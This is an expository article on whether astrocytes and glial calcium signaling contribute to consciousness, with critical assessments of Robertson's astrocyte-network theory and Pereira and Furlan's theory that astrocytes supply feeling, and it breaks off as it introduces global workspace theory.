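# Astrocytes and Glial Signaling as Possible Contributors to Consciousness

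## What astrocytes are and how they signal

Astrocytes are a type of glia, the cells of the nervous system that are not neurons. They are found in the brain and spinal cord and do not fire nerve impulses. Other glia include oligodendrocytes, which wrap nerve fibres in insulation, and microglia, the brain's immune cells. The word glia comes from the Greek for glue, as Ashhad and Narayanan note in *Stores, Channels, Glue, and Trees* (2018), and neuroscientists long regarded these cells as little more than that. Opinion began to shift around 1990, when researchers watched calcium rise and spread inside astrocytes in response to a chemical that neurons release. Many researchers now think astrocytes also release chemicals that change how nearby neurons behave.

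Consciousness here means experience, such as how a ripe tomato looks or how a toothache feels, which is lost under general anaesthesia. Most scientific theories of consciousness refer only to neurons and the connections between them. A few researchers argue that astrocytes generate all or part of experience. Others think that astrocytes play a role in regulating neurons, or that they matter little.

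### Shape, territory and numbers

"Astrocyte" means "star cell", but the star shape is partly an artefact of staining. The usual stain marks a protein in the cell's internal skeleton that is found only in the thicker branches. Labelling the whole cell reveals a much bushier shape, with several main branches and thousands of finer branchlets and leaflets, some only tens of nanometres thick, that fill the gaps between neurons. Some branches end in endfeet, which press against blood vessels. In mouse cortex, 99.8 percent of astrocytes touch at least one vessel, according to the review *On astrocyte-neuron interactions* (Khakh, 2025).

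Each astrocyte has its own territory. In healthy rodent brains, neighbouring territories overlap by no more than about 5 percent, though those of human astrocytes in the upper layers of the cortex overlap more. Gap junctions connect neighbouring astrocytes at their borders through channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from one cell to the other. In the striatum, they link hundreds of astrocytes into a network, sometimes called the astroglial syncytium.

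Writers often say that a single human astrocyte covers up to two million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. *Uniquely Hominid Features of Adult Human Astrocytes* (Oberheim, Takano and colleagues, 2009) estimated this figure from cell size. The study used tissue surgically removed from 30 patients, 23 of them with epilepsy, and measured 50 astrocytes of the common cortical type. These averaged 143 micrometres across, against 56 in rodents, which makes them 2.55 times as wide and about 16.5 times the volume. Combining that ratio with published volumes for rodent astrocytes and published synapse densities gave 270,000 to 2 million synapses per human astrocyte, against 20,000 to 120,000 per rodent astrocyte. The 2 million figure is based on the largest astrocytes of the rodent hippocampus and assumes the rodent density of synapses. With the human density, it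 falls to about 1.5 million. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the exact figure is unreliable.

Oberheim and colleagues speculated that the computing power of the cortex might grow with the size of these territories. But Khakh points to recent work that found primate astrocytes to be larger than those of mice but not much more complex, so human astrocytes may simply be scaled-up versions of mouse astrocytes.

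The number of astrocytes in the human brain is uncertain. Commonly quoted totals, such as those in *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), are 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the data cannot justify the figure of 86 billion neurons and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. The other cells are not all glia. *The human cell count and size distribution* (2023) gives 87 billion non-neuronal cells and assigns 30 billion of them to blood vessels and similar tissue. That leaves about 57 billion glia, or a third of all brain cells. Khakh estimates that glia make up roughly half of all brain cells, and astrocytes alone 20 to 40 percent. All of these estimates are far below the old textbook claim of ten glia for every neuron.

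Glia-to-neuron ratios also differ by region and species. Direct counts in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (2026) gave 1.5 glia per neuron in human temporal cortex and 0.4 in mouse primary somatosensory cortex. *Special characteristics of human astrocytes and their roles in brain homeostasis* (2026) gives one astrocyte for every 1.4 neurons in human cortex and one for every three in mouse cortex.

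### Housekeeping

Much of what astrocytes do is chemical maintenance. Glutamate, the transmitter most neurons use to excite one another, has to leave the synapse quickly because too much of it overexcites neurons and can kill them. Purushotham and Buskila (2023) report in *Astrocytic modulation of neuronal signalling* that astrocytes remove about 80 percent of the glutamate. They convert it to glutamine and pass that back to neurons, which use it to make new transmitter.

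Astrocytes also remove excess potassium. Each nerve impulse leaves some potassium outside the neuron, and a build-up brings neighbouring neurons closer to firing. Astrocytes absorb the excess mostly through a channel called Kir4.1 and spread it through gap junctions to areas with less potassium. When experimenters disabled Kir4.1 in astrocytes, the cells could no longer clear potassium and glutamate properly, and nearby neurons became hyperexcitable.

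Astrocytes also feed neurons by taking up glucose from the blood, turning much of it into lactate and exporting the lactate for neurons to burn. They also hold most of the brain's glycogen, the storage form of glucose. Khakh reports that a comparison of gene activity in astrocytes from 13 regions of the nervous system found 825 astrocyte-enriched genes common to all 13, and takes their pattern to show that metabolism is the cell's core function.

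The maintenance astrocytes perform complicates experiments on their role in awareness. If researchers disable astrocytes and an animal becomes less aware, its neurons may simply have lacked fuel or been exposed to too much potassium.

### A calcium signal, step by step

Astrocytes lack the machinery for nerve impulses, and a voltage change in one of them fades within a few micrometres. A rise in calcium can travel much further. In outline it goes like this:

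1. A transmitter binds a receptor on the astrocyte's surface. Glutamate and ATP can both do this, and so can norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline), which a small cluster of brainstem neurons, the locus coeruleus, releases widely in the brain during arousal.
2. The receptor switches on an enzyme that splits a small messenger molecule, inositol trisphosphate or IP3, from a lipid in the cell membrane.
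3. IP3 diffuses to the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of internal membranes that holds calcium at a thousand or more times the concentration of the surrounding fluid. There it opens channels, the IP3 receptors, and calcium flows out.
4. The escaping calcium makes neighbouring IP3 receptors open more readily, so the release feeds itself and moves along the cell as a wave. At high concentrations calcium closes the same channels, which ends the release, and the cell then clears the calcium away.
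5. Calcium and IP3 pass through gap junctions into the next astrocyte and restart the release there. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also escapes into the fluid outside, where it binds receptors on other astrocytes and sets them off from step 1.

Ashhad and Narayanan add that stronger stimuli produce larger signals. A weak stimulus opens a few IP3 receptors and produces a local signal, while a strong one opens enough of them to produce a wave. In striatal astrocytes, Khakh distinguishes frequent "microdomains" a few micrometres across, local waves in parts of a branch, and global waves that include the cell body and most of the branches. These signals typically last several seconds or longer. Astrocytes rely mainly on the type 2 IP3 receptor and neurons on type 1, so geneticists can disable the astrocyte pathway while largely sparing the neuronal one.

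The division of labour in step 5 is clearest in cultured cells. Fujii, Maekawa and Morita (2017), in *Astrocyte calcium waves propagate proximally by gap junction*, touched single astrocytes with a glass pipette. Within about 65 micrometres of the touched cell, calcium stayed high for two minutes or more. Beyond that, out to about 200 micrometres, it rose only briefly. A drug that blocks ATP receptors shrank the outer zone to a fifth of its area but did not change the inner zone, whereas drugs that block gap junctions removed nearly all of both. Fujii and colleagues concluded that gap junctions carry the wave near its start, and that cells there release ATP, which diffuses outward and carries the wave the rest of the way. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* (2012) describes an older account, in which each astrocyte the wave reaches releases more ATP.

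### The tripartite synapse

Textbook diagrams of a synapse show a sending neuron and a receiving neuron. Many researchers now include the astrocyte whose leaflets lie around the junction, and call the three together a tripartite synapse. In the mouse striatum, the nearest astrocyte process is typically about 50 nanometres from an excitatory synapse.

The idea is that traffic runs in both directions. Transmitter from the sending neuron reaches receptors on the astrocyte and raises its calcium, and the astrocyte in turn releases substances that act on one or both neurons. That release is gliotransmission, and the substances are gliotransmitters. The main candidates are glutamate, D-serine, ATP and GABA:

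- Glutamate from astrocytes can excite nearby neurons.
- D-serine helps to activate the NMDA receptor, a glutamate receptor on neurons that many synapses need in order to strengthen, and so may play a part in learning.
- ATP breaks down outside the cell into adenosine, which can increase the inhibition of neurons.
- GABA inhibits neurons directly. Purushotham and Buskila describe mice whose astrocytes lacked an enzyme for making it, and the steady background inhibition of neurons in the cerebellum and striatum fell by about three quarters.

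How much gliotransmission occurs in a healthy adult brain is in dispute, above all for glutamate.

### From the culture dish to the awake mouse

Once biologists could grow astrocytes in culture without neurons, they found that the cells can make virtually every kind of transmitter receptor, as *Physiology of Astroglial Excitability* (2020) recounts. Early work on such cultures, which *Plasticity of Neuron-Glial Transmission* (2015) reviews, also showed that norepinephrine triggers the lipid reactions that produce IP3. In 1989 Enkvist, Holopainen and Åkerman reported that glutamate raises calcium in cultured rat astrocytes.

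In January 1990, Cornell-Bell and colleagues published the paper in *Science* that made the subject famous. They loaded cultured astrocytes from the hippocampus with a dye that glows when it binds calcium, then added glutamate. Calcium rose promptly and oscillated, and the rises often travelled as waves within single cells and from one cell to the next. They suggested that networks of astrocytes might form "a long-range signaling system within the brain". Much of the later speculation about astrocytes and consciousness comes from that suggestion.

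Astrocytes in a dish may behave differently from those in a brain, however. The 2012 review found that waves between astrocytes had been observed in the retina and in the white matter of newborn animals, but not in the grey matter of the cortex, either in slices or in living animals. Khakh notes that they have not been seen in the striatum either. Oberheim and colleagues did see them in slices of human cortex, in 25 of 28 trials with neuronal firing blocked and in all seven without the block. But they triggered the waves artificially in every trial, using a laser pulse to release calcium inside one astrocyte. Astrocytes can evidently pass calcium signals to one another, but it is much less clear how often they do so in a working brain, without artificial stimulation.

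Experiments on awake mice then showed that calcium can rise in many astrocytes almost at once. In 2013 Ding and colleagues, in Maiken Nedergaard's laboratory, startled mice with puffs of air. Astrocytes responded across the whole patch of cortex under the microscope, and drugs that block norepinephrine receptors suppressed the response. *Norepinephrine controls astroglial responsiveness to local circuit activity*, by Paukert, Agarwal and colleagues, followed in 2014. Science News reported that year that the mice had to walk on a treadmill, and that astrocytes in several brain regions responded. The trigger was walking, though reviewers sometimes describe this as a startle experiment too. Depleting the brain of norepinephrine abolished the effect. Light shown to a mouse's eyes seldom activated astrocytes in the visual cortex on its own, but it activated them strongly when norepinephrine arrived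 at the same time. Paukert and colleagues inferred that norepinephrine primes astrocytes to respond to local activity.

Later work also links large astrocyte calcium signals to norepinephrine. In *Distinct temporal integration of noradrenaline signaling by astrocytic second messengers during vigilance* (2020), a sudden air puff to the face released norepinephrine and produced large calcium rises in astrocytes. *Distinct astrocytic modulatory roles in sensory transmission* (2023) found that in mice, the large calcium event on arousal depends on both IP3 and norepinephrine. *Astrocytes*, a 2025 review, cites an opinion piece that went as far as calling norepinephrine the "master regulator". If that is right, the largest astrocyte signals in awake animals are widespread mainly because norepinephrine arrives everywhere at once, and only partly, if at all, because waves pass from cell to cell.

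### Terms and positions

Philosophers and neuroscientists distinguish the level of consciousness, which is how awake or aware a creature is, from its content, which is what the creature is aware of at a given moment. The level is low in dreamless sleep. When someone wide awake looks at a lemon and then a lime, the level stays the same while the content changes from yellow to green. Because norepinephrine rises with arousal, the mouse experiments are mostly relevant to level.

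A constituent of an experience is part of the experience, while an enabling condition is something the experience needs but doesn't include. In a game of chess, the moves are constituents and the light in the room is an enabling condition. Blood supply is the standard example of an enabling condition in the brain. A person loses consciousness within seconds without it, but nobody takes blood flow to be part of what seeing a tree is. Constituents and enabling conditions are hard to tell apart by experiment because removing either one ends the experience.

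Type identity theory holds that each kind of experience is identical to a particular kind of physical state, as lightning is identical to an electrical discharge. If pain is the activity of certain nerve fibres, a creature without that kind of activity feels no pain, even if it groans. Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing, complaint and efforts to get away, so a system with a silicon circuit in that role would be in pain. Functionalists who think astrocytes contribute to experience should therefore accept that anything doing the same job could replace them, but identity theorists need not.

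Researchers who have considered astrocytes and consciousness fall into roughly four camps. Some hold that experience occurs in the astrocyte network, with neurons supplying its input. Others hold that astrocytes supply one part of experience, such as feeling, and neurons another. A third camp holds that astrocytes regulate the neurons on which experience depends. Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) fits this view, as it describes neuron-only brain models as leaving out a layer of regulation. The fourth camp holds that an explanation of experience needs only neurons, and that astrocytes, like the blood supply, keep those neurons working.

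## Robertson's theory that experience occurs in the astrocyte network

James Robertson, an American neurologist, has argued since 2002 that experience occurs in the astrocyte network and that neurons only supply its input. According to MDPI's *Author Biographies* page, he holds a medical degree and a doctorate in molecular biology and anatomy, and retired in 1984. In his papers, he reinterprets other people's experiments and reports none of his own.

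Robertson calls the synapse the "penultimate" stage of information processing in the brain and the astrocyte network the last. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, neurons carry signals about its colour and shape to the cortex, but on this theory the experience of seeing it occurs in the astrocytes. This goes much further than the claim that astrocytes affect thought and memory, which many neuroscientists who study these cells would agree with.

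### How the theory changed

Robertson's first version of the theory, the astrocentric hypothesis of 2002, claimed that protoplasmic astrocytes, the common bushy type in grey matter, store memories and bind attended sensory information into consciousness. Binding means combining features that the brain processes separately, such as a tomato's colour, shape and position, into one experience.

Robertson (2013) proposed in *Astrocyte domains and the three-dimensional and seamless expression of consciousness* that experience occurs in the matrix formed by astrocyte territories, which fit together like three-dimensional tiles. In his account, neurons determine which parts of the matrix become active and in what order, and that sequence is the stream of consciousness.

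Robertson (2018), in *The Gliocentric Brain*, located experience more specifically in gap junctions, which cluster into plaques where the channels pack together in a nearly crystalline array. He suggested that experience occurs when synaptic activity activates these junctions, and that a memory forms when they become fully crystalline. In his account, how long they stay crystalline determines whether the memory is fleeting or lasting, and recalling it crystallises them again. He compared the junctions to "pixels" on a three-dimensional screen and put their number in the quintillions, which looks too high. Multiplying his figure of about 30,000 gap junctions per rodent astrocyte by 27, his figure for how much larger a human astrocyte is, and then by a generous 70 billion astrocytes gives about 57 quadrillion, less than a tenth of one quintillion.

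In 2018, Robertson still gave calcium a role in experience. He linked a fast calcium rise, about 98 milliseconds after stimulation, to consciousness, and a slower rise to working memory and the beginnings of longer-term memory.

In *The Astroglia Syncytial Theory of Consciousness*, Robertson (2025) dropped the claim that calcium waves carry experience, which critics had objected to because the waves pass between astrocytes too slowly. He now gives the waves a role in memory and holds that electrical signals carry experience by spreading through the whole astrocyte network within hundreds of milliseconds. His main new evidence is a laboratory experiment in which an electrical signal crossed a bridge of astrocytes between two separate groups of neurons. He also changed his account of memory, replacing crystalline gap junctions with epigenetic changes, which are chemical marks on a cell's DNA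 that alter which genes it uses.

Over 23 years, Robertson has therefore changed the proposed mechanism a good deal but kept the location the same. A theory can be right about where something happens before anyone knows how, but the change means that this one depends mostly on Robertson's general arguments for putting experience in astrocytes.

### The binding argument

His central argument runs roughly as follows:

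1. The cortex splits sensory information into parts. Different areas process different features of an object, and the signals do not all arrive at the same moment.
2. Experience is nevertheless unified. We see one red, round tomato.
3. The parts must therefore come together somewhere in the brain.
4. No neuron or group of neurons brings them together.
5. The astrocyte network receives signals from synapses all over the cortex, and gap junctions join it into a single structure.
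6. So experience occurs in the astrocyte network.

Robertson supports the claim about neurons by quoting William James and Vernon Mountcastle. James wrote in 1890 that no cell or group of cells in the brain stands out as the "keystone" of the whole system. Mountcastle, the physiologist who discovered that the cortex is organised in columns, wrote in 1997 that it remained an enigma how scattered patterns of neural activity become "perceptual wholes". Robertson proposes that the astrocyte network is the keystone.

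Few neuroscientists would dispute that the cortex divides up sensory information, or that it has no obvious neuronal centre. The weak step is the assumption that the parts have to meet in one place. A conference call between people in five cities is one conversation because each person can hear and respond to the others, even though it doesn't take place in any one room. Experience might be unified in a similar way, by separate areas of cortex influencing one another. In 1991 the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name "Cartesian theatre" to the idea of a single place in the brain where everything comes together for consciousness, and argued that no such place exists. Robertson compares experience to a cinema screen, which is very close to the idea Dennett was attacking, but cites Dennett only in support of a different point.

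Even if binding does need one place, the astrocyte network is hardly a better candidate than the neurons, because it is spread over the same cortex. Its cells form a single network because they are connected, but neurons are connected too. The corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres, contains over 200 million nerve fibres, and Robertson himself describes it as a binding structure. He cites Roger Sperry's view, based on studies of patients whose corpus callosum had been surgically cut, that each hemisphere then has its own consciousness. This evidence doesn't favour astrocytes over neurons, because the operation cuts both the nerve fibres and the astrocytes around them.

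Robertson could reply that the kind of connection matters, because gap junctions make the interiors of astrocytes continuous with one another, whereas neurons mostly communicate across a gap. But gap junctions also join some inhibitory neurons, as Robertson pointed out in 2018. They join heart muscle cells too, which helps the heart contract as a unit. Nobody takes the heart to be conscious, so physical continuity can't be enough for experience, and Robertson doesn't explain why it should be necessary.

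Robertson argues against one neuronal alternative, some researchers' proposal that neurons bind features by firing in a shared rhythm of 30 to 90 cycles per second, known as gamma synchrony. He objects that this rhythm persists under anaesthesia and that it does not correspond to neuronal firing in the way its proponents first supposed. These are reasonable objections to gamma synchrony, but they don't rule out binding by some other neuronal process.

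### Seamless tiles and seamless experience

Robertson also notes that astrocyte territories fill the cortex in three dimensions without gaps, and that experience is three-dimensional and without gaps too. He takes this match as a reason to think the tiling provides a "template" for experience and conscious memories.

Even the anatomical match is weaker than it looks. Neighbouring human astrocytes overlap more in the upper layers of the cortex than rodent astrocytes do, so the tiles are less neat in the species whose experience Robertson wants to explain.

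The larger problem is that a representation need not share the features of what it represents. A computer can store a photograph of a cloudless sky in separate memory cells scattered across a chip. Vision has similar mismatches. Each retina has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but people don't see a hole there, even with one eye closed. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field, but people don't see a seam down the middle. The centre of gaze takes up far more of the visual cortex than an equal area at the edge, but it doesn't look enlarged. Seamless experience therefore doesn't require a seamless structure, and finding such a structure is little reason to think that experience occurs there.

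One could drop the claim that the tiling resembles experience and argue only that contiguous territories make it easier for the network to collect information from every part of the cortex. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that the network does anything conscious with the information.

### A network with one voltage

Robertson (2025) relies heavily on the finding that the astrocyte network is isoelectric, meaning that its cells have nearly the same voltage. Gap junctions offer so little resistance that charge entering one astrocyte quickly spreads to its neighbours, which evens out their voltages. Robertson quotes the researchers' conclusion that the network behaves electrically "as a singular unit". He takes this as the physical basis for unified experience, arguing that the network can gather signals from local synapses and transmit them throughout the cortex fast enough to bind them.

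Uniform voltage might explain why experience is unified, but it makes the variety within experience harder to explain. If every astrocyte had exactly the same voltage, the network would have a single value at each moment, which couldn't represent both a red tomato and the green cloth around it. Local departures from the shared voltage would have to do that, and the more the theory relies on them, the less uniformity explains. Robertson's 2018 pixel comparison is also hard to reconcile with uniform voltage, because pixels are useful only if they can differ from one another. He doesn't say how the two ideas fit together.

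Robertson reports that the astrocyte networks of the cerebellum and spinal cord are also isoelectric, and he counts both as parts of the larger network. He treats this as support for his theory because it shows that the property is general. But people remain conscious after losing most of the cerebellum, and a person whose spinal cord is cut at the neck can still see, hear and think. If an isoelectric network were enough for experience, losing these parts should noticeably change a person's experience, or the parts should have experiences of their own. Robertson needs another feature that distinguishes the cortex, and the obvious candidates, such as the kind of information it receives and how its areas are connected, are features of neurons.

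### Synapses that keep rebuilding themselves

Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores memories by changing the strength of synapses. Robertson objects that memories can last a lifetime, but the molecules involved are short-lived. He points out that the postsynaptic density, a dense layer of proteins on the receiving side of a synapse, is replaced every hour. In 2018 he also wrote that actin filaments, which shape the receiving side, are replaced in 40 seconds, and that microtubules, which serve as tracks for transport inside the neuron, have a half-life of ten minutes. He quotes the writer John McCrone, who asked "how the heck do these synapses retain a stable identity" under such conditions. Robertson concludes that synapses cannot store memories and that astrocytes must.

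McCrone's question is a good one, but replacing the parts of a thing doesn't always destroy it. A choir can keep its repertoire for a century, although no singer stays that long, because new members learn from old ones. A synapse could keep its strength in a similar way if its existing proteins influence which ones replace them and how many. Astrocytes also have to replace their molecules. Robertson suggests that small RNA molecules, which pass between astrocytes through gap junctions, have a role in memory, but he says they last several days. Chemical marks on DNA might last much longer, but neurons have DNA too, so this would be no reason to prefer astrocytes.

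The experimental evidence on memory still favours neurons. Brzostowicki (2026), in *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’*, describes the established view that small groups of neurons switch on during learning, undergo lasting changes, and fire again during recall. Some researchers now argue that astrocytes also hold part of the memory, but a lack of tools has delayed attempts to prove that they have a role in recall.

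Even if Robertson were right about memory, he could still be wrong about experience. People with severe amnesia can lose the ability to form lasting memories of events and still be fully awake, talk, and feel pain, so the mechanism that stores long-term memories could be separate from the one that produces the experience of the moment.

### Human astrocytes in mouse brains

Robertson's remaining arguments concern what is special about human astrocytes. Two of the nine premises in *The Syncytial Theory of Consciousness* (2025), the preprint of his latest paper, are about them. He says that human neurons have changed relatively little in evolution, whereas human astrocytes have grown enormously, and that primates have three types of astrocyte that other mammals lack. He puts the volume of a human astrocyte at 27 times that of a rodent astrocyte. Oberheim and colleagues measured it at 16.5 times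 in 2009, but human astrocytes are much larger on either figure.

In 2018 Robertson added an argument from neuron density. A mouse brain has about 142,000 neurons per cubic millimetre and an elephant brain about 6,000. He infers that as brains grew and neurons became sparser, astrocytes took over "sentient functions". But density is a poor guide to how much neurons can do. An elephant's brain is roughly ten thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, so it has far more neurons in total despite the lower density.

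Robertson's "most conclusive" evidence is an experiment from the laboratories of Maiken Nedergaard and Steven Goldman. In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) injected the forebrains of newborn mice with human glial progenitor cells, which can mature into astrocytes and other glia. The mice had deficient immune systems, so they did not reject the cells. The team had labelled the cells with a fluorescent protein to find them later, and examined the brains between two weeks and 20 months after the injection.

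Many of the human cells had spread through the cortex and hippocampus and matured into astrocytes. They kept their human size and shape and formed gap junctions with the mouse astrocytes. Calcium signals travelled through them three times as fast as through the mouse cells. In slices of hippocampus, long-term potentiation was stronger and lasted longer. Many neuroscientists think this lasting strengthening of synapses after repeated stimulation is the basis of memory.

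The animals also learned better in four tests:

- In the Barnes maze, a mouse on a round table with holes around its edge has to find the one hole that leads to an escape box.
- In the object-location test, it has to notice that a familiar object has moved.
- In tone fear conditioning, it learns that a sound predicts a foot shock.
- In contextual fear conditioning, it learns that a particular place does.

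Because injecting any new cells into a brain might have an effect, the team also gave some mice progenitor cells from other mice. Scientific American's *Human Cells Make Mice Smarter* reports that the mice with human cells did better than both the mice given mouse cells and ordinary mice. The improvement therefore came from something about human glia rather than the graft itself.

Davila, Thibault and colleagues (2013) explain in *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo* that the human astrocytes produced the improvement through TNFα, a signalling molecule better known for its role in inflammation. TNFα caused the mouse neurons to insert more AMPA receptors at their synapses, and these receptors carry most of the fast excitatory current between neurons. The improvement did not come from greater release of D-serine by astrocytes or of glutamate at synapses.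 When the team blocked TNFα with drugs, the gains in both learning and long-term potentiation disappeared, according to Scientific American's *Human Brain Cells Make Mice Smart*. So the human astrocytes made the mice better learners by strengthening connections between neurons, as one would expect if astrocytes regulate the neurons on which cognition depends. This doesn't support the idea that cognition has moved into the astrocyte network, and it fits poorly with Robertson's claim that synapses cannot store memories.

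There is also some doubt about which human cells were responsible. Davila and colleagues note that progenitors that never matured into astrocytes may have contributed. *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* (2022) mentions only "a few studies" that have used the method since, and at least one of them adds to the doubt. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, the transplanted human cells mostly became precursors of oligodendrocytes rather than astrocytes. Cells carrying a mutation linked to Alzheimer's disease nevertheless improved spatial learning and memory, especially in male mice. The researchers called such transplants a very complex model and urged caution in interpreting the results.

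Robertson thinks it reasonable to conclude from Han and colleagues' experiment that the mice with human astrocytes were "more conscious" than ordinary mice. He reasons that consciousness is the basis of learning and of declarative memory, the kind that people can put into words.

This doesn't follow, even if learning requires consciousness. Something necessary for an ability can stay the same while the ability improves, just as a pianist needs hands to play but doesn't need more of them to play better. It is also doubtful that all learning requires consciousness. People with severe amnesia can get better at a skill over several days while insisting each time that they have never tried it, so at least some learning happens without conscious memory of the earlier practice.

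"More conscious" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a higher level of consciousness or richer content. Han and colleagues tested memory and learning, and their results don't distinguish a mouse with richer experience from one with the same experience and stronger synapses. The increase in long-term potentiation can be explained without a change in consciousness, since the team measured it in slices of brain tissue.

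### Kindred views

One of Robertson's predecessors, the neuroscientist Robert Galambos, proposed in 1961 that glia are essential to memory and to innate and learned behaviour. He was struck by early electron microscope images, in which nerve fibres seemed to wander through a huge mass of glia, and he doubted that the brief electrical activity of neurons could account for behaviour that unfolds over hours or years. According to Robertson, neuroscientists ignored the idea. Galambos's claim was mainly about memory and behaviour, though, and one could accept it without thinking that experience occurs in glia.

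The neuroscientist Andrew Koob brought a similar view to a wider audience in his book *The Root of Thought*. In a Scientific American interview with Lehrer about the book, Koob suggested that calcium waves in astrocytes could be "our thinking mind". On this account, neurons handle the senses and the muscles, and without astrocytes they could manage only reflexes. He also suggested that spontaneous bursts of calcium in astrocytes might grow into waves and produce the seemingly random thoughts of dreams. Koob presented all this as speculation and left open whether thought belongs to astrocytes alone or to astrocytes and neurons together. He supported his view with the claim that glia make up nearly 90 percent of brain cells, but recent estimates put the figure between a third and a half. He also relied on calcium waves, which Robertson has since abandoned as the carrier of experience.

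In their 2021 book *Glial Man*, Yves Agid and Pierre Magistretti go less far than Robertson, who quotes them as saying that astrocytes are "likely a necessary, if not sufficient, condition" for explaining consciousness. The phrase "if not sufficient" could mean "though not sufficient" or "and perhaps even sufficient". On the first reading, they claim much less than Robertson does, because astrocytes could be necessary in the way that blood supply is, without any experience occurring in them.

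## Pereira and Furlan's theory that astrocytes supply feeling and neurons supply information

Alfredo Pereira Jr., a philosopher of science at São Paulo State University in Brazil, and Fábio Furlan, a physiologist at the University of Marília, began from Robertson's idea that astrocytes are the last stage of conscious processing. In *On the role of synchrony for neuron-astrocyte interactions and perceptual conscious processing* (2009), they proposed a way for information to pass from neurons to astrocytes. In later work with co-authors, Pereira gave neurons a larger role in the mind than Robertson does, proposing that neurons identify what is happening and astrocytes produce a feeling about it.

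According to this theory, when someone sees a large dog running towards them, neurons identify the dog and judge its speed, while a pattern of calcium in the astrocyte network makes the sight frightening or delightful. Psychologists call the goodness or badness of an experience its valence.

### The loop, step by step

The details vary from paper to paper, but the loop runs roughly as follows:

1. Neurons process a scene. Their combined currents produce local field potentials, which are voltage changes that an electrode can pick up in the fluid around a group of neurons.
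2. Field potentials in different areas fall into step. Neurons that are active together release more glutamate at once, and enough of it pushes a nearby astrocyte over the threshold for a calcium rise.
3. Calcium therefore rises in astrocytes at many places at the same time. Pereira and Furlan call this the "carousel effect", and contrast it with a "domino effect", in which a rise spreads outwards from one place.
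4. The separate rises merge through gap junctions into one large pattern. The pattern combines the parts of the scene, and variations in its strength, or amplitude, give the scene a valence.
5. Astrocytes act back on neurons, mainly by releasing glutamate that opens NMDA receptors outside the synapse. Calcium then enters the neurons slowly and keeps them active for longer. A good feeling strengthens the neurons' activity and a bad one weakens it, which affects what the person does and remembers.

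In *Astrocytes and human cognition* (2010), Pereira and Furlan describe a single astrocyte as a "Local Hub" that combines signals from the cells around it and the whole astrocyte network as the "Master Hub" that combines results from several brain areas.

### Evidence for each step

The neuronal part of the loop is based on measurements. In *The Dynamical Signature of Conscious Processing*, Pereira, Foz and da Rocha (2017) discuss an experiment by Melloni and colleagues. The experimenters flashed words for 33 milliseconds and made some of them invisible by varying the brightness. Volunteers matched 94.5 percent of the visible words correctly and did no better than chance with the invisible ones. Only the visible words produced synchrony between distant brain areas, 80 to 120 milliseconds after the flash. But the electrodes were on the scalp, so the experiment doesn't show whether astrocytes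 took part.

Some evidence suggests that synchrony raises calcium in astrocytes. Purushotham and Buskila report that astrocyte calcium corresponds to how synchronised the neighbouring neurons are. Mathematical models of single astrocytes have a threshold of the kind Pereira's theory requires, and he also cites ferret experiments in which a slight drop in synaptic transmission greatly reduced astrocyte responses. He proposes that the fast gamma rhythm releases enough glutamate to cross the threshold, while the slow delta rhythm of deep sleep does not. This would explain why experience fades in deep sleep, but he gives no measurement to support the proposal.

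Other findings fit the theory less well. Paukert and colleagues found that light alone seldom activated astrocytes in the visual cortex of mice, so the neurons' response to light was usually not enough to activate them. The cell-culture study *Activity changes in neuron-astrocyte networks in culture under the effect of norepinephrine* found astrocyte activity that did not follow neuronal activity. Norepinephrine is an alternative explanation for the carousel effect, since it reaches astrocytes in many places at once whether or not the neurons there are synchronised.

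In *Large-scale calcium waves traveling through astrocytic networks in vivo*, Kuga, Sasaki and colleagues (2011) recorded hundreds of astrocytes at once in the hippocampus of living mice and saw calcium waves spread through almost all of them. The waves depended on neuronal activity, as Pereira's theory requires. But the team recorded from one region, so the experiment doesn't show that waves combine information from several. The waves also came with a drop in the flow of red blood cells, whereas Pereira expects astrocytes to increase blood flow to the most active areas.

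The evidence that astrocytes influence neurons is better. Alzforum's *Neurons Found Marching to the Beat of the Glial Drum* reports that Giorgio Carmignoto's group found glia inducing synchronous inward currents in hippocampal neurons. Purushotham and Buskila describe work in living animals in which astrocyte calcium helped switch the state of the cortex by changing glutamate levels outside the cells. These results support a loop between astrocytes and neurons, but they don't show that the loop carries a feeling.

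### Consciousness as information plus feeling

Pereira, dos Santos and Barros (2013), in *The Calcium Wave Model of the Perception-Action Cycle*, distinguish three modes of processing. In the automatic mode, information passes straight from the senses to the muscles. In the unconscious mode, neurons also recognise patterns and give them meaning. Processing enters the conscious mode only when that meaning triggers a calcium wave in the astrocytes, which produces a feeling and in turn affects the neurons.

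Pereira (2013), in *A Commentary On De Sousa's "Towards An Integrative Theory Of Consciousness"*, gives the immune system as an example of processing without feeling, because it distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones without our noticing. He also separates feelings, which he considers always conscious, from emotions, which are changes in the body and behaviour that can continue unconsciously.

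The claim that nothing is conscious without feeling seems to have counterexamples if feelings have to be good or bad, since someone can glance at a grey wall and not care about it either way. If any experience counts as a feeling, the claim is true by definition, but then it gives no reason to think that valence or astrocytes make the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. Pereira uses "feeling" in both senses. His examples include love and boredom, but he also counts the qualities of perception among the states that astrocytes help to produce.

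### The astrocyte network as a global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. In his global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store, the workspace, and the brain broadcasts it to all the other processes. The person can then remember it, talk about it and act on it.

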